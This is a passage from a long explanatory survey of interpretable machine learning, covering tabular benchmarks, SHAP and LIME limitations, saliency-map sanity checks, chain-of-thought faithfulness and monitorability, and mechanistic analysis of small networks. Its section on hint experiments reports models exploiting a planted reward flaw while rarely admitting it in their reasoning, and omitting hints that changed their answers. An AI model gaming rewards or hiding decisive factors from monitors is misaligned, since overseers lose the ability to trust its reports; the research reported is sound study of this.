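Benchmarks that cover many data sets are more informative than a few well-known examples, which may be unrepresentative. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines came first overall. Their lead was clear in predicting numbers but slight in yes-or-no tasks, where most of the other methods were hard to rank. The study included no black boxes, so it can help someone choose among readable models but can't show how their accuracy compares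 with that of black boxes.

*TabArena* (2025) includes both kinds, and its organisers keep adding new methods. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give results for 99 entries on TabArena's 51 data sets in *TabAbax*. They are developing a competing model, which the table below leaves out. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, depends on how often a method beats the others, not by how much. The last column is the average percentage by which the best method on each data set reduces the listed method's error.

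| Method | How it predicts | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Large pretrained neural network | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | Many trees, each correcting the last | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | One table per input, some pair tables | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | Average of many trees | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

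All except TabPFN-3.5 are tuned ensembles, each combining several versions of one model. A single tuned configuration of the explainable boosting machine, which would be easier to read, has a rating of 1,220.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats a common claim that explainable boosting machines are about as accurate as XGBoost and random forests. The benchmark mostly supports this. If the best method on a data set had an error of 10, the gaps in the table would put XGBoost at about 12.2, the explainable boosting machine at about 12.6 and the random forest at about 13. The linear model, the most readable method in the table, would be much less accurate, with an error of about 15.

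The explainable boosting machine falls further behind XGBoost when predicting numbers than when choosing categories. On the 38 data sets with categories, the best method would remove 22.1% of the explainable boosting machine's error and 20.1% of XGBoost's. On the 13 data sets with numbers, the figures are 16.4% and 11.1%. The claim that readable models lose little or no accuracy is therefore safer for predicting whether a person will repay a loan than for predicting the price of a house.

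TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model that its developers train once, on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives it a table of past customers with known outcomes, along with the new applicant, and it returns a prediction without further training. Its parameters are the same for every lender, so no part of the network contains a rule about this lender's customers. Its error in the same illustration would be about 10.8, and the ratings imply that an explainable boosting machine would beat it on only about 3% of data sets. Its developers report almost the same rating, 1,866, in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

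In the original 2025 table, the best method's error was only 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's. The increase to 20.6% is probably due more to better competing methods than to any change in the machine itself. Older comparisons, such as those Rudin relied on in 2018, didn't include these methods.

Even so, foundation models aren't always more accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested several models on 88,413 survey respondents. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, a method similar to XGBoost, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a foundation model. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 wouldn't matter. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for all the respondents, while TabICL took 19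 minutes on a graphics processor. The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of model. Target leakage occurs when an input gives away the answer, as a question about heart medication might in a test for undiagnosed heart disease.

A hospital or lender therefore can't use an average over 51 data sets to determine how much accuracy it would lose with a glass-box model. It has to test both glass-box and black-box models on its own data, and Rudin's weaker proposal would require it to report the results.

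Benchmarks may also underestimate readable models because they hold the data fixed. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Her team gained more by interpreting a model, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them before training again. But a team can also train a black box on the corrected data, so the example is a better reason to build a readable model during development than to use one for the final decisions.

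### Why a simple accurate model may exist

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, the set of different models that predict about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model of the kind considered, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

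where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept.

A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. Suppose there are 10,000 short rule lists, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the set. The chance that the set contains at least one of them is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or more than 99.99%. If each list's chance is 1 in 10 million, that probability falls to 0.1%. Real rule lists aren't independent, since similar lists tend to be in or out of the set together, but the size of the set matters for the same reason.

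Noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set of models with nearly the best accuracy. If 70% of people with identical records are rearrested, no model that uses only those records, however complex, can be right about more than 70% of them. Many simple models may come close to that limit. Small samples add to the effect. If a model is right on two-thirds of 1,000 test cases, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a small difference in accuracy between two models may be chance.

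In the cardiovascular screening study, models with nearly equal overall scores made different predictions. The foundation models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the explainable boosting machine, although TabICL's overall score was within 0.001 of the boosting machine's. Some respondents must therefore have received quite different risk estimates from TabICL and the boosting machine. A hospital that chooses the readable model loses almost no overall accuracy, but it still has to justify choosing a model that rates a patient as high-risk when an equally accurate one doesn't.

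Rudin presents the argument as a reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist, not as a proof that every problem has one. She also warns that they may be hard to find. A failed search could mean that no such model exists or that the search wasn't good enough.

### Images, sound and open-ended text

The benchmarks above contain only tables. In a photograph, the inputs are the brightness and colour of each pixel. The same pixel may be part of a bird's wing in one photograph and sky in the next, so a table showing how its brightness affects the prediction would be useless. Sound recordings have the same problem, because one measurement of air pressure gives almost no information about which word someone spoke. The review *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* (2026) concludes that the trade-off depends on the domain and that image tasks often need deep networks.

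Rudin's main counterexample is the bird-recognition network that matches wings to training photographs. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But a deep network still computes each similarity, so a reader can see that the network matched one wing to another, but not whether it responded to the colour, the shape or the lighting. These results give some support to the claim that making a model readable doesn't reduce its accuracy, but only for this partial kind of readability.

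Readable models would be valuable for images, because networks can pick up misleading patterns there too. In one case Rudin cites, a network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which marked the type of machine that took the image. The network couldn't rely on that clue at a hospital with different equipment.

For open-ended text, the claim has almost no support. A list of telling words may be enough to sort complaints into five categories, but no rule list or points score comes close to a language model at answering a complaint. To write an answer, the model repeatedly chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice depends on all the text so far. Anyone who wants readable decisions in a task involving such text has to settle for making part of the process readable.

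### Letting a language model fill in the form

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes the Glassbox Framework, which uses a language model to extract facts from documents and a readable model to make the decision. The readable model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on those pointing to it. Leonelli describes the framework as a research direction rather than a finished system and illustrates it with a hypothetical claim for benefits.

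1. Experts and legal authorities choose the variables and arrows. In the example, employment, income, residency and contributions determine eligibility.
2. A language model reads the claimant's file and proposes a value for each variable. It finds that she is unemployed but also sees weak signs of regular income.
3. The Bayesian network flags the conflict, and the language model rereads the evidence on income. This time it finds that she has none.
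4. The Bayesian network calculates the probabilities: 91% that she is unemployed, 83% that she has no income, 97% that she is resident and 88% that her contributions are sufficient. It gives an 87% probability that she is eligible.
5. A language model turns the result into ordinary prose.

The claimant can challenge a specific variable, such as her contribution record, and an auditor can check whether the diagram matches the law. If the law required all four conditions, the probability of eligibility couldn't exceed 83%, the figure for the least certain condition. The network's estimate is higher, so it must sometimes count people who fail a condition as eligible, and a reader can ask whether the law allows that. Nobody could notice this from a language model that answered only "eligible, 87%".

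The second, third and fifth steps still depend on a language model whose internal steps nobody can follow. The most serious problem is translating the file into variables, which Leonelli calls unsolved. The same fact can appear as a direct statement, a denial or a hint in a bank statement, and the same phrase can refer to different variables in different files. The translation might even reverse a relationship, making a condition seem more likely when the evidence for it is missing. The Bayesian network would then calculate correctly from false inputs. If the language model gets each of four variables right 97% of the time, independently of the others, about 11% of files will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.97^4$).

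Leonelli's partial remedy is to treat the language model's findings as evidence rather than established facts. For example, if 20% of claimants in similar circumstances are unemployed, and the finding "unemployed" is ten times as likely for someone who is unemployed as for someone who isn't, the probability that the claimant is unemployed rises to 71% instead of 100%. This prevents one confident mistake from deciding the case. But someone still has to establish that the ratio is ten rather than two, and a language model's own confidence scores don't provide it.

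If the program keeps asking after a conflict until the answers agree, it may also remove a contradiction that reflects the claimant's real situation. For example, a claimant may be unemployed and have a small regular income from freelance work. An official should see both readings, not just the final one.

An opaque translation is less of a problem when people can check its results. The agency could show the claimant "18 months of contributions" next to the passage it came from, and she could correct it without knowing how the language model found it. Checking is harder for a variable such as "made reasonable efforts to find work", because extracting it already involves much of the judgment. The language model would then be making part of the decision, and the readable model would only record the result.

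Leonelli argues that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. That is true for reading a long file, but the agency in this example could ask the claimant for the four facts on a form. It would then need no language model, and the remaining decision would be as readable as a points score.

The choice of variables is a legal and political decision as well as a technical one. A Bayesian network that learned its structure from past decisions might reproduce an agency's habit of refusing benefits to certain people, even when the law entitled them to those benefits. If officials write the structure themselves, they may leave out a circumstance that the law requires them to consider. Leonelli notes that experts may disagree about the variables and that no established procedures exist for settling such disputes or letting claimants challenge the design. He also warns that a detailed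 record may give a wrong decision more authority than it would have without one. A claimant would therefore need a way to argue that a variable is missing and to correct the ones the agency chose.

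## Tests of whether explanations match what the model did

A lender or hospital that keeps a complex model can't explain a decision by showing the rule that produced it. For models that work on tables or images, the usual substitute is feature attribution, which divides credit for an output among the inputs. For a language model, it may be the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Researchers who compared both with what the models did found that attributions are often a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed, and that a language model's written reasoning often omits something that changed its answer. Both kinds of explanation can still be useful if someone checks them.

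### How attribution methods divide up a score

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complex model in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain why a program classified an email as spam, LIME makes thousands of copies of the email with random words deleted and runs the program on each. It then looks for a short weighted sum of words, $g$, that comes as close as possible to the program's outputs, $f$, by minimising

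$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ runs over the altered copies, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, so those copies count for more. The user sets the maximum number of words in the sum, and the weights of those words are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no weighted sum will fit well if the model behaves very irregularly even close to the case. They suggested measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it to the user. This takes almost no extra computation, since the program has already run the model on the copies.

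The other leading method, SHAP, comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied his method to models. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 50 (the numbers are invented). The score would be 0 with neither her income nor her debts, 10 with only her income, and 20 with only her debts. Together, the two inputs add 20 points more than they do separately. To divide these extra points, SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the points each one adds.

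| Order | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income first | 10 | 40 |
| Debts first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

Income therefore gets 20 of the 50 points and debts get 30. The general formula for the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only that group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

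Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have three properties they wanted. The shares add up to the difference between the output and a base value, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other inputs. The method is less objective than this makes it sound, because the proof applies only after someone has decided what the output is "without" an input.

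### The choice of a reference applicant

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the program calculates a result "without her income" by substituting income values from one or more reference applicants. Suppose the applicant earns \$50,000 and owes \$10,000, and the shares above compare her with reference applicant A, who earns \$20,000 and owes \$30,000. The lender could have used B instead, who earns \$35,000 and owes \$12,000.

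| What the model receives | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The reference's income and debts | 0 | 20 |
| Her income, the reference's debts | 10 | 40 |
| The reference's income, her debts | 20 | 30 |
| Her income and debts | 50 | 50 |
| Share for income | 20 | 20 |
| Share for debts | 30 | 10 |

Her debts mattered most when she was compared with A, but her income mattered most when she was compared with B. Both answers are correct, because one explains why she scored 50 rather than 0 and the other why she scored 50 rather than 20. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an "important" input may simply be the one that differs most from the reference.

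In real credit data, too, an input's importance depended on the reference group. *Do not explain without context* (2021) found this for one customer's risk of falling behind on a loan, as predicted by a model with ten inputs. Programs often use the average prediction as the base value, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no possible case with that prediction. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that the person asking for the explanation choose the reference deliberately.

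For a points score, the Shapley value of an input is its points minus the reference group's average for that input. The American method described earlier, which compares a refused applicant with those who just passed, gives the same values. In that example, late payments counted 24 points against the applicant, debts 11 points in her favour and account age 2 points against her, leaving her 15 points short. Applicants who just passed are a good reference group for a refusal, since she presumably wants to know how she differs from people who got the loan.

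A dishonest lender could also choose a reference group to get the explanation it wants. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier work in which manipulated reference data badly distorted SHAP explanations, though it also argues that the choice makes little difference if the reference data resemble the training data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that routine data preparation, such as grouping numbers into bands, also changes SHAP explanations of the same model, and that someone could exploit this. An auditor who receives a list of shares should therefore ask for the reference group and the preparation steps too.

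### Maps that barely depend on the model

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

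Maps of plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. Its maps looked almost the same when the network's parameters were entirely random, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted them as explanations of a network that had learned nothing. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. After several layers had been made random, the bird was still visible in its map, but the map no longer agreed with the original about which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

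*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and produced visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed the test. The task probably matters because almost any map looks right on a picture of a single object against a plain background. The reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that saliency maps in general are reliable. A hospital still needs to run the test on its own scans, because a method that passed on pictures of birds may fail on them.

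### Methods that disagree

Companies often run several attribution methods on one prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One had seen two explanations for the same loan differ on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

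Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four data sets. One set of models used only seven inputs to predict whether the COMPAS score would rate a defendant as high-risk. For a neural network on this task, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more about a network that sorted news articles by topic, with most pairs agreeing on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

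Some of this disagreement is harmless. Suppose a readable score gives 5 points for each year in a job and 2 points for each \$1,000 of savings. An applicant has two years and \$8,000, and the average applicant has four years and \$7,000.

- A gradient method ranks the job first, because another year adds 5 points and another \$1,000 adds only 2.
- A method that multiplies the gradient by the input ranks savings first, with 16 points against 10.
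- SHAP ranks the job first but counts it against her, with −10 points for the job and +2 for savings.

All three are true of this score, and they seem to conflict only if someone presents each as "the most important reason". But with a neural network, the disagreement may also come from a method that fits the network badly, and a user can't tell from the results which is the cause. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

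*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more. That would spare practitioners from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what the model did.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that shares can't reliably show what would happen if an input changed, although people often use them for this. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the share it would get if its function were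 the whole model.

For example, suppose a model uses only debts to score applicants, and gives one applicant a score of 50 and the reference group an average of 30. Completeness fixes the share for debts at 20, whether paying off \$1,000 would raise her score to 55 or lower it to 45. The share depends on her score and on the scores of people who may be very different from her, so it doesn't show whether paying off debt would raise or lower her own score.

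Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, there is a model that has both, provided the kind of model is flexible enough to bend in different ways near her and far from her. Most neural networks are. Now suppose someone uses the shares to judge whether a model behaves in one way or another near the applicant, such as rising or falling with her income. Specificity and sensitivity are the chances of being right in the two cases. For the least favourable models,

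$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether the output would go up or down if an input increased, and whether the network was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing.

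These results are a problem for lenders who tell applicants to improve whichever input has the worst share. They don't show that the shares fail at their intended purpose, which is to explain why an output differs from the reference. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, where all of these methods recover the weights.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes proportionally faster than an input does, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five reruns at random values would detect this with a probability of

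$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^5 \approx 92\%$$

and would never raise a false alarm. If ten inputs can change together, the same test takes about 20,000 reruns. A lender can afford that for a small network, though perhaps not for a large language model.

### What later work repaired

The main practical improvement, a modest one, is that researchers increasingly treat the reference as part of the explanation instead of a software setting. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises reporting it with every attribution. This removes a good deal of false disagreement.

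*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines how the ranking of a model's inputs can change when a company retrains the model on the same data. Income and the debt-to-income ratio usually move together, so a model can rely on either. Caraker and colleagues write that over 20 retrainings, SHAP might rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the SHAP values. In their tests, this brought reversals below 1% and ranked interchangeable inputs as tied.

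The average is useful to a scientist who wants to know which inputs carry information about repayment, but it is the wrong answer for an applicant, because the lender used only one of the 25 models to refuse her. If that model relied on her income, then income was the reason, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on her debts. The instability gives her a reason to ask why the lender picked that model, much as with the equally accurate models in the accuracy comparisons.

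Nobody has removed the obstacle that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, and a recent test found signs of it in a new setting. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 patterns of activity inside a language model and compared the share it assigned to each pattern with the effect of adjusting that pattern directly. The shares correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect but had no detectable correlation with its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated with direction at 0.41. As with loans, SHAP gave a rough idea of what mattered but not of the direction of its effect.

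### Why written reasoning looks like a list of steps

A chain of thought looks much more like a record of decision steps than a list of shares does. A language model that assesses a benefits claim might write that the claimant earned \$300 last month, that the limit is \$500, and that she therefore qualifies. Anyone can follow and check each step. The text is also part of the computation, because the model uses everything it has written so far to produce the next token. In a long multiplication, it may depend on the intermediate results it has written down.

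A model doesn't have to use the reasoning it writes to reach its answer. Every token passes through the whole network, and for an easy question that may settle the answer before the written reasoning starts. Training rewards likely text and correct answers, neither of which requires the text to describe what the network computed. The model can therefore write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in another way.

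One test is to alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, it probably didn't depend on that step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports from this work that models could still reach the right answer after such changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the same experiments, treats faithfulness as varying with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A lender therefore can't rely on a general claim that a model's reasoning is faithful and would need to test it on loan applications.

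### The hint experiments

The best-known tests change the question instead of the reasoning.

1. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. She asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. She keeps the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. She counts how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

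If 200 answers switch after a researcher adds a hint, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the mention rate is 25%. A few answers will have switched by chance, so she should also measure how often answers switch without a hint. The method is convincing because she planted the hint and so knows what caused most of the switches.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A. The models tended to choose A for the new question too, and their arguments for it almost never mentioned the pattern.

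Those models had little training in reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested two that had much more, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Anthropic also trained models in settings with a planted flaw that let them earn a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

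The 25% rate covers only the cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all written reasoning is false. The rest of the text may describe real work. The hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. One sign is a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that contradict each other, with a different argument each time. For example, a model might say both that river X is longer than river Y and that Y is longer than X. At least one of the arguments can't be what decided the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests, but none was entirely faithful.

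*Lie to Me* reports that a test of three reasoning models also found them substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. The test used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Models that improve from a low base can still leave things out of their explanations often, as Anthropic's figures show.

A model that passes a hint test may still be unfaithful in other ways, because experimenters can test only for the causes they thought to plant. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also cites the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not what happens inside the network. Direct evidence requires examining the network's internal activity.

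### Whether a monitor can rely on the text

Some researchers now study a narrower property, monitorability, which is whether a person or program reading the reasoning can tell when the model is doing something that matters. This differs from faithfulness because reasoning can be accurate and still omit the decisive factor. *Lie to Me* describes work that found such omissions, with large differences between families of models. Suppose a model that screens job applications marks a candidate down for having too little experience and for his age, but mentions only his experience. Its explanation is accurate but no use to a monitor. Because models differ so much in what they omit, a bank that had approved written reasoning as a safeguard after testing one model would have to repeat the tests before switching to another.

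Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a good defence of written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). They argued that the hint experiments mostly use hints so simple that a model doesn't need to write about them. When they used clues that took real work to decode, the models almost always wrote the work down. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative when a task is too hard for the network to do without writing. This is much more reassuring about elaborate plans than about benefits decisions, because a claimant's name can influence a network without any written working.

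### When an imperfect explanation is enough

An explanation can be inaccurate and still reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, and was right on 94% of posts it hadn't seen. LIME showed that the program relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The exact weights in the explanation didn't matter, because anyone could see that the program had learned something useless and could confirm it in the data.

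An incomplete explanation is often enough for duties to test a system, document its weaknesses and watch it in use, because it only has to raise a suspicion that someone can check in another way. Reading many cases also helps. If written reasoning mentions an improper influence in only 25% of the cases it affects, an auditor who reads ten affected cases has a 94% chance of finding at least one mention ($1 - 0.75^{10}$), assuming the omissions are independent. If the rate is 2%, the chance falls to 18%. So a regulator can get some use out of explanations that usually leave out the cause, but not if they nearly always do.

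The person affected has only one case, and at a rate of 25% she would most likely see nothing. An explanation is enough on its own for her only if she can check the part that matters. She can contest a false fact without knowing whether the rest of the reasoning is complete, like the man whose benefits stopped because of wages earned by someone with the same name.

A lender that must give the actual reasons for a refusal can use an attribution to pick out candidates, but it should then test each one by improving that input in the applicant's file and running the model again. If the score doesn't change, the lender should drop that reason. It should also try changing some inputs together, since two may matter only in combination. The reruns alone may be enough for the explanation that European law requires.

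Neither attribution scores nor a model's written reasoning is enough to show that a factor played no part in a decision. A network may have used a claimant's postcode even if its attribution score is small, and her nationality may have affected the outcome even if the reasoning never mentions it. To test for this, an agency accused of discrimination would have to change the nationality in a large number of files, along with any details that reveal it, and compare the model's decisions before and after.

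## Attempts to understand small neural networks completely

Feature attributions and written reasoning reveal little about the computation inside a network, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out directly. They have the best chance of explaining it completely in small networks, where the amount of arithmetic isn't the obstacle. Researchers have found the method that one network uses to add, but a serious attempt to fully explain a network with only 432 parameters failed. Networks trained to have very few connections are easier to read, but they take a lot of computing power, and studying them doesn't directly explain the networks people already use.

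### A network that adds by turning

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. On that clock, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than a full turn.

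The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, so it must have learned a general method.

That method turns numbers into angles. In one part of the computation, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6°. The network handles 50 + 80 in three steps:

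1. It looks up the sine and cosine of each number's angle. Leaving out full turns, the angle is 70.1° for 50 and 328.1° for 80.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of the total angle, using the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$ and the matching one for sines. The total is 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°.
3. It compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer and scores each answer by the cosine of the difference. The angle for 17 is also 38.2°, so 17 gets the highest possible score, 1.

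One angle isn't enough, because 25 has an angle of 35.0° and scores 0.998. The network therefore repeats the process with four other sizes of turn and adds up the scores. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the total for a possible answer $c$ is

$$\sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each size of turn. The table sets all five weights to 1 for simplicity.

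| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five sizes of turn, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and using it in place of those scores reduced the error on unseen pairs. They also found that the rotation method developed gradually during training, beginning well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

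They describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. That seems fair for the method, although the remaining 5% means the formula doesn't exactly describe what every parameter does. A person can follow the whole method even though the network has more than 200,000 parameters. But modular addition has a simple mathematical structure that people already understood, and there is no reason to expect a similar formula for predicting who will repay a loan.

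Even on a simple task, researchers may need the right mathematical tool to recognise a network's method. Networks that multiply on a clock face seemed to use every size of turn, which suggested that their method was much less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of the analysis, because the network replaces each number with an exponent and multiplies numbers by adding their exponents. On a seven-hour clock, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 is 5 more than 7. When the researchers analysed the exponents, they again found only a few sizes of turn.

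An explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different methods for the same addition task. A company that had explained one network would have to recheck the explanation after retraining.

### A stricter test of full understanding

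The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to explain neural networks, holds researchers to a numerical standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7, the correct answer is "third".

These networks read one number at a time and keep a few running values, called hidden neurons. If $h_t$ is the list of running values after $t$ numbers and $x_t$ is the next number, the update is

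$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t)$$

where $W^{hh}$ and $W^{hi}$ are tables of parameters and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A third table turns the final running values into a score for each position.

The smallest network ARC describes in detail compares two numbers using two hidden neurons and ten parameters. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. In that version, one neuron ends up holding the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn these into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. The trained network does nearly the same thing but makes about one mistake in 13,000.

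For ARC, an explanation of a network is an estimate of its accuracy that someone has deduced from its parameters instead of measuring it on examples. ARC judges such an estimate in two ways:

- It compares the estimate with random sampling. Running a network that is right 95.3% of the time on 10,000 random lists would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good deduction should do at least as well with the same amount of computing.
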